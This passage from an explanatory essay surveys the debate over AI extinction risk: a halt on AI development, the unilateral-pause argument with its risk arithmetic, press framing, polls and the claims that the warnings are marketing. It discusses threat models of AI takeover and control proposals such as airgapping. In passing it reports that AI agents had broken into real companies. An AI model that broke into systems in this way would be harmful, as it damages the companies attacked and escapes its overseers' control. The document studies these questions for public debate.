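Enforcement would also become harder with time. If better methods halved every year the computing power needed for a dangerous AI, the legal limit would have to fall to about a thousandth of its original level within ten years. Inspectors can find a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, but a limit that low might cover equipment that universities and small firms own. To deal with this, Yudkowsky proposes setting the limit low and early, and using the time to find a safer way forward.

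### Lost benefits and concentrated power

A halt would delay whatever good a safe superintelligence could do. On the extreme assumption that it would end all death immediately, a one-year delay would lead to about 60 million deaths, the number of people who now die each year. Extinction would kill 8.3 billion, so the delay would save lives on average if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. A year that gave researchers time to make real progress could easily lower it by that much.

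A 30-year halt would have to lower the risk by about 22 percentage points. That is impossible if the risk starts at 10% to 20%, but easy to imagine if it starts at 95%. The calculation favours building AI quickly because it assumes that AI would end all death at once, which no machine would do. It also ignores everyone who would be born later if humanity survived. Counting them makes extinction much worse and a long delay easier to justify. In the TIME article, Yudkowsky said he might exempt AI trained only for biology, which would keep some of the medical benefits, but he would drop the exemption if it complicated the ban.

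Concentrated power is harder to fix. A worldwide halt needs an authority that can inspect every large data centre, and a government with influence over the inspectors might quietly exempt itself. Yudkowsky rules out such exemptions, but a rule alone would not stop the states that enforce it from breaking it. Allowing development to continue could also concentrate power, because a few companies might control machines that nobody else could match.

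Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. People who give quite different odds of extinction can agree on some restraint, but they disagree about what to do if their rivals refuse to stop.

### Stopping alone

Scott Alexander started an argument about this in the autumn of 2026 with a post called *Against SURA*. SURA, his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is the view that a company, employee or country that takes the risk seriously should stop at once, even if others carry on. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, summarizes the post and replies to it in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026).

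Both men want a global pause, which Alexander calls Plan A. Alexander doubts it will happen, and thinks much of humanity's chance of survival lies in Plan C, in which companies keep racing and the outcome depends on how careful the leaders are. He argues that if careful companies stop and their worried employees quit, less careful rivals will build superintelligence. Decker (2026) agrees in *Three Points About AI Safety*, arguing that a company needs a lead over its competitors to afford expensive safety work, and that trailing companies would catch up during a pause. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.

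Mowshowitz says Alexander's strongest point is that Plan A will probably fail. But he thinks a person needs a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone, and he expects reasonable forms of stopping to help even without a global pause. He also argues that people who leave AI companies and warn of the danger do get attention. Coxon's resignation supports this, since it led the BBC to ask Hinton about the chance of extinction, though it has not yet led to a pause.

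The odds affect this choice too. Suppose a careful company is ahead in the race, and the risk of extinction is 20% if it builds superintelligence first, 40% if a careless rival does, and 5% if everyone pauses. If the careful company stops and everyone else follows with probability *q*, the risk is 5*q* + 40(1 − *q*) percent, which is less than 20% only if *q* is above about 57%. If the risk is instead 95% with the careful company and 98% with its rival, and still 5% if everyone pauses, stopping is better whenever *q* is above about 3%. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's pessimism has little reason to care who wins the race, so even a small chance that others will follow is enough reason to stop.

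The company may not have to stop for good. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one company pause its work on more capable AI, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody follows. In the example with a 20% risk, suppose a failed pause costs the company part of its lead and raises the risk to 22%. The pause is then worth trying if *q* is above about 12%, instead of 57%. Irving also doubts that companies are always more willing to promise a pause if it depends on others pausing, because a company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether the others had paused.

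*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply to another critic, in which he allows for some of this. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments. His second is a pause agreed among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepts that they may fail to agree.

That critic was Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he objects that Plan C is in practice the same as openly trying to dominate the world with AI. In both cases, a small group decides that it is the good side and must build a dangerous technology before the bad side does. Alexander could answer that some companies are more careful than others. But every company in the race has an incentive to believe that it is one of the careful ones, and if several act on that belief, each gives the others a reason to go faster.

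## Public framing: how the debate reached the public and how each side describes the other

The regulation Hinton wants and the treaty Yudkowsky wants are both unlikely unless many voters and politicians take the danger seriously. Few of them had heard of it before 2023. It has since received heavy news coverage in two separate periods. Much of the public argument has focused more on the people giving the warnings, and whether they should give them, than on the five premises.

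### The extinction statement and the Munk debate

Hinton left Google at the start of May 2023, a few weeks after the open letter asking for a six-month pause and Yudkowsky's reply to it in TIME. On 30 May the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 signers, including Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

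The sentence contains no probability, no explanation of how AI might kill people and no policy. That made it easy to sign, since people who put the risk at 1% and at 90% could both agree with it. The signatures are good evidence that many experts thought the subject deserved attention, but they don't show that those experts accepted Yudkowsky's reasoning. The headline of Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* suggested that the statement might be "more of the same hype". Governments were more receptive. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how people discuss risk in public, notes that the question soon reached the White House and 10 Downing Street, and that Britain held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November.

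On 22 June 2023, the Munk Debates, a Canadian series in which the audience votes before and after each debate, considered the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had organized the pause letter, spoke in favour. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against. Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the resolution and 33% disagreed.

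According to Munk Debates (2023), only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions by the end. Global Nerdy, a technology blog, reports a 4% gain for LeCun and Mitchell's side. That gain made them the winners under the rules of the contest, but about 63% or 64% of the audience still agreed with the resolution they opposed, so each camp could truthfully claim a success.

It is hard to tell from the vote how persuasive the arguments were, because the same three-point shift would have resulted if 10% of the audience had moved one way and 7% the other. People could also interpret the word "poses" differently, since someone who thought extinction very unlikely could still call AI a threat.

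### A book and a quiet period

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025 with praise from many prominent people, but some reviewers who shared its worry disliked the writing. Transformer's *Book Review* found the core arguments fairly intuitive and the comparisons with evolution elegant, but called the prose "unbearably smug and self-satisfied". It also complained that the book spends five pages on nuclear reactors while making too little use of experiments on real AI systems.

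The reviewer thought Yudkowsky and Soares had described their policies "in the most shocking way possible". They want an international authority to monitor any cluster of more than eight of the best chips of 2024, and they discuss bombing data centres that break the rules. The reviewer pointed out that the threat of force backs all international agreements, so Yudkowsky and Soares could have made the same proposal sound much more ordinary. A reader replied that the book was quite readable and asked which of its arguments the reviewer disputed. The reviewer did dispute one, finding no good explanation in the book of why an AI with different goals would necessarily exterminate people, but mostly criticised the book's presentation.

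A month later, Hinton signed the open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence, which Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, celebrities, politicians and religious leaders also supported. Fortune (2025) reports that a poll by the Future of Life Institute, published with the letter, found that the public generally agreed. In March 2026, however, a podcast interview with Soares appeared under the title *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). According to its introduction, more than 30,000 people had signed the pause letter, but everyone then seemed to move on to using AI for work, school and their children's birthday parties.

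Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action because people avoid thinking about death, cannot connect the warning to their own lives and underestimate exponential growth. For example, if AI's ability on some measure doubles every five months, it grows about 28-fold in two years. Someone who expected it to keep gaining the same amount every five months would predict less than a sixfold rise.

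Trippenbach and colleagues found that concern rises when the message is about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. This finding is useful to campaigners who want support for regulating AI in general, but less so to Yudkowsky, because a voter worried about jobs may be satisfied with retraining programmes and unemployment pay, which would not prevent a superintelligence.

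### Coxon, Hubinger and the scientists' letter

A quiet period in the public debate ended on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes his accusation that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes another post from the same thread, which says that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that this "is not a marketing stunt".

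People had resigned over safety before, but this time Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and was staying, agreed in public. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger said Coxon was right and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes him as writing "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and reports that he put the chance of extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Some later coverage attributed that figure to Coxon.

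Hinton had been giving similar odds for years. Axios suggests that the figure caused such alarm because AI researchers and the public understand it differently. Inside an AI company, 10% can mean that someone is very uncertain about something unprecedented. To everyone else, it sounds like a safety warning, as in Hinton's comparison with a bus. The researchers' meaning is less precise but hardly more comforting, because the risk could be much higher than 10% as well as lower.

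The political response was contradictory. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk endorsed finding ways to pace the development of the most advanced AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence. President Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX", but that same month he signed an accord with AI companies committing them to some safer practices.

On 13 October about 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, published an open letter calling for an international body to set containment measures for AI and keep a register of serious security incidents. Landymore (2026), in *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control*, reports that they also wanted developers to immediately start "airgapping" models capable of hacking, which means disconnecting them from the internet. BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made*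 (2026) presents the letter as a warning about further break-ins like those of the summer. These proposals do not depend on the extinction argument, since a scientist who rejected premise 5 could have signed because agents had already broken into real companies.

### Godfathers and doomers

News outlets introduced the October letter differently. The Reuters article, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), led with the number of signers. Nichols's headline, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026), put two names first, and Landymore's mentioned only the "Godfathers of AI".

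Journalists call Hinton, Bengio and LeCun the "godfathers of AI", which implies that the inventors of a technology have special knowledge of where it will lead. But the three disagree about the danger, so the nickname can't settle the question. Hinton and Bengio take the existential threat seriously, while LeCun called the idea "preposterously ridiculous". *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) used the nickname for LeCun too in June 2023. The three men's expertise also bears more on what neural networks can learn than on how governments would respond.

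"Doomer" has the opposite effect, since it makes a claim about AI sound like the product of a gloomy temperament. Kennedy's interview with Hinton in November 2026 refers to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "Doomer Dario" and notes that people like to call Hinton a doomer too. The label also groups together people who want very different things. Amodei runs a company that is trying to build the technology, Hinton wants to slow it down, and Yudkowsky wants governments to shut it down. Kennedy defends Hinton by asking why anyone would not listen to a man who has devoted his life to the science of AI. That is a reason to hear Hinton out, but like the label, it is an argument about his character.

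People who take the risk seriously also argue this way. In his essay on the corporate-plot theory, Alexander remarks in brackets that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried, which invites readers to suspect LeCun's motives without addressing his reasons. *Book Review* compares Yudkowsky to Cassandra, the prophet of Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed. The comparison assumes that Yudkowsky is right, which he has to prove.

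Facts about a speaker matter when outsiders have to take that person's word. Coxon reported that senior researchers expressed more fear in private conversations than they did to the press, and his willingness to give up a lucrative job makes his report more believable. But whether premise 3 is true does not depend on whether he left.

### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

Some of the best-known critics of extinction warnings also criticize the AI industry. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender wrote an influential 2021 paper with two colleagues on the dangers of large language models. When the pause letter appeared in 2023, they and their colleagues answered that it focused on imaginary future minds instead of what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking other people's data and flooding the world with synthetic text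 and images. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* similarly urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Big bang, low bar* replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Pointing to present harms doesn't show that extinction is unlikely enough to ignore. But the critics can answer that attention is limited, and that focusing on a speculative danger takes it away from people whom an unfair algorithm has already denied a loan or a job.

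*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of this answer into three claims that must all be true: hype and investment have increased, talk of extinction caused the increase, and the increase drew attention away from present harms. According to the paper, the second claim is doubtful because the release of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the talk, and the third is doubtful because companies show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

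Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on individuals. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter.

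Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment it slightly raised their rating of AI's capacity to cause such harms. Every group in the third and largest experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

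The one sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments. With that many tests at the 5% threshold, three or four would appear significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After correction for multiple tests, the result narrowly missed the threshold, and in the third experiment the difference was small and in the other direction. The experiments are therefore good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or misinformation.

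The experiments are weaker evidence about the critics' main concern, how institutions spend time and money. A participant can give every risk a high rating, but a parliamentary committee with ten hearings a year has to choose their topics. The experiments also measured responses to a few headlines, not to years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that the experiments leave open the effects on political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

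A government that sets up an institute to study extinction might take the money from its work on discrimination, or it might hire technical staff who improve both. The public register of AI break-ins proposed in the scientists' letter would help companies that agents attack now as well as people who worry about a later takeover. Even if the critics are right about institutions, their objection shows only that extinction warnings do some harm, not that any of the five premises is false.

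### Whether the warnings are marketing

Other critics think the warnings serve the companies that make AI. The Wire Science compares companies that warn about their own technology to Dr Frankenstein holding the pitchfork, and suggests that drawing attention to a hypothetical threat costs them far less than dealing with the harm they are already causing. A warning can also work as an advertisement, because customers may infer that an AI powerful enough to end humanity can handle routine business tasks such as accounting. Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or deliberate fear marketing, since it came weeks before Anthropic was due to go public.

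The companies might also want regulation that only they can afford. If a safety rule cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue would have to spend twice what it takes in. The rule would protect the large company from competition even if it did nothing for safety. This objection can hold even if executives sincerely fear extinction, because they may still find it easiest to support the safety rules that hurt them least.

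Alexander considers all these theories clearly false. His first reason is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. Most of the researchers in the 2024 survey that found such widespread concern were academics with no company affiliation. Hinton left Google before he began to campaign. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, even though this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

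Alexander also shows that the warnings are older than the companies. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he joined a long discussion with Yudkowsky and others about how to prevent a superintelligence from destroying humanity. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared a race in which developers neglected safety. The adviser he hired to work on the problem proposed a coalition of AI laboratories, and recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how to raise more money.

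This is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the fear to sell their products. But the companies and the early warnings share a history. *Book Review* notes that Brockman was an avid reader of Yudkowsky before he co-founded OpenAI, and that Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to their first major backer. Altman once said that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". The belief that AI could become immensely powerful led some people to warn against it and others to build it, and a few did both. The early belief of AI company leaders in the danger is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't show that they are honest in how they invoke the danger now.

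Alexander therefore goes too far when he calls every version of the theory false. He refutes the claim that the fear is fake, but not the claim that companies benefit from it or shape regulation to suit themselves. The best way to test the second claim is to examine each proposed rule. An expensive licence could well favour large companies, and Hinton's proposal for independent evaluators might too if small developers had to pay for them. Yudkowsky's proposal could not favour large companies, because it would stop their main business.

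### The money behind each side

Within days of Coxon's resignation, many accounts on X began attacking people who warn about AI. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from dozens of these accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack. Some posts called effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, a "doomer cult". Others linked AI safety to the "woke left" or criticized METR. All nine lines of attack predated the resignation but increased sharply after it.

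Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts linked to the AI industry, the White House and political groups working for the industry. They included the political advocacy group Leading The Future and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this advocacy. The attackers' favourite accusation is that money is behind their opponents' campaign, and Johnston argues that this applies equally to the attackers.

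The study shows that people with a financial interest helped spread the backlash, but not that they directed it, since an account that repeats an attack may be following instructions or may simply agree. Johnston searched for accounts promoting these attacks, so the sample cannot show what share of all criticism came from the industry. The sample also included commentators with no known industry ties and a few on the left who dismiss safety fears as hype.

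Johnston acknowledges that many well-funded groups promote warnings about AI and deserve scepticism as well. Some of their donors also have a stake in the industry. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has funded AI safety research for many years, led Anthropic's first large round of investment in 2021. It would therefore be misleading to describe the dispute as industry money against disinterested scientists, or as rich alarmists against ordinary users. Money affects how often people hear an argument, so the number of posts on either side is poor evidence of how many people independently hold a view.

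### What the polls measure

Polls show widespread worry about AI, but the results depend heavily on the question. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers more kinds of worry, and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares political groups.

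| Poll of US adults | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News and YouGov, October 2025 | How likely is it that AI would destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Yahoo News and YouGov, October 2025 | How likely is it that AI would become too advanced for humans to control? | 63% somewhat or very likely |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival"? | 73% somewhat or very concerned |
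| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Will AI do more harm than good in your day-to-day life? | 53% more harm |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Which concerns you more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so? | 52% humans, 33% agents |

The questions are close paraphrases except for the words in quotation marks. Only the first is about whether extinction, or something like it, is likely, and the question about daily life is not about extinction. A person who sees a 2% chance that AI will threaten human survival could reasonably be very concerned, so the 73% cannot be taken as the share who believe extinction will happen.

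Headlines often lose these distinctions. In September 2026 The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of people in a poll saw at least a moderate risk. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) used the word "fear", and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) used "terrified". People who see a moderate risk may be afraid, terrified or neither.

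The last row of the table matters most for Hinton and Yudkowsky's argument, which is about AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Most people are more worried about what other people will do with AI. Some of the 53% who thought AI likely to destroy humanity may have been imagining a dictator or a terrorist using AI. They would have good reason to want safeguards against misuse, but would not necessarily accept premises 2 and 3.

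SmarterArticles remarks on how many people expect disaster and carry on as before. In the Yahoo News survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. This may mean that people give little thought to their answers about extinction. But someone could also reasonably believe in the danger and keep using a chatbot, because one customer who stops will not slow the industry.

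On policy, the public seems closer to Hinton than to Yudkowsky. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. When the pollsters offered four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The second group did not endorse a halt as long as the one Yudkowsky wants.

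The worry has also become more partisan. In 2023, YouGov found that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. This is a particular problem for Yudkowsky, because a formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the US Senate, and neither party usually holds that many seats.
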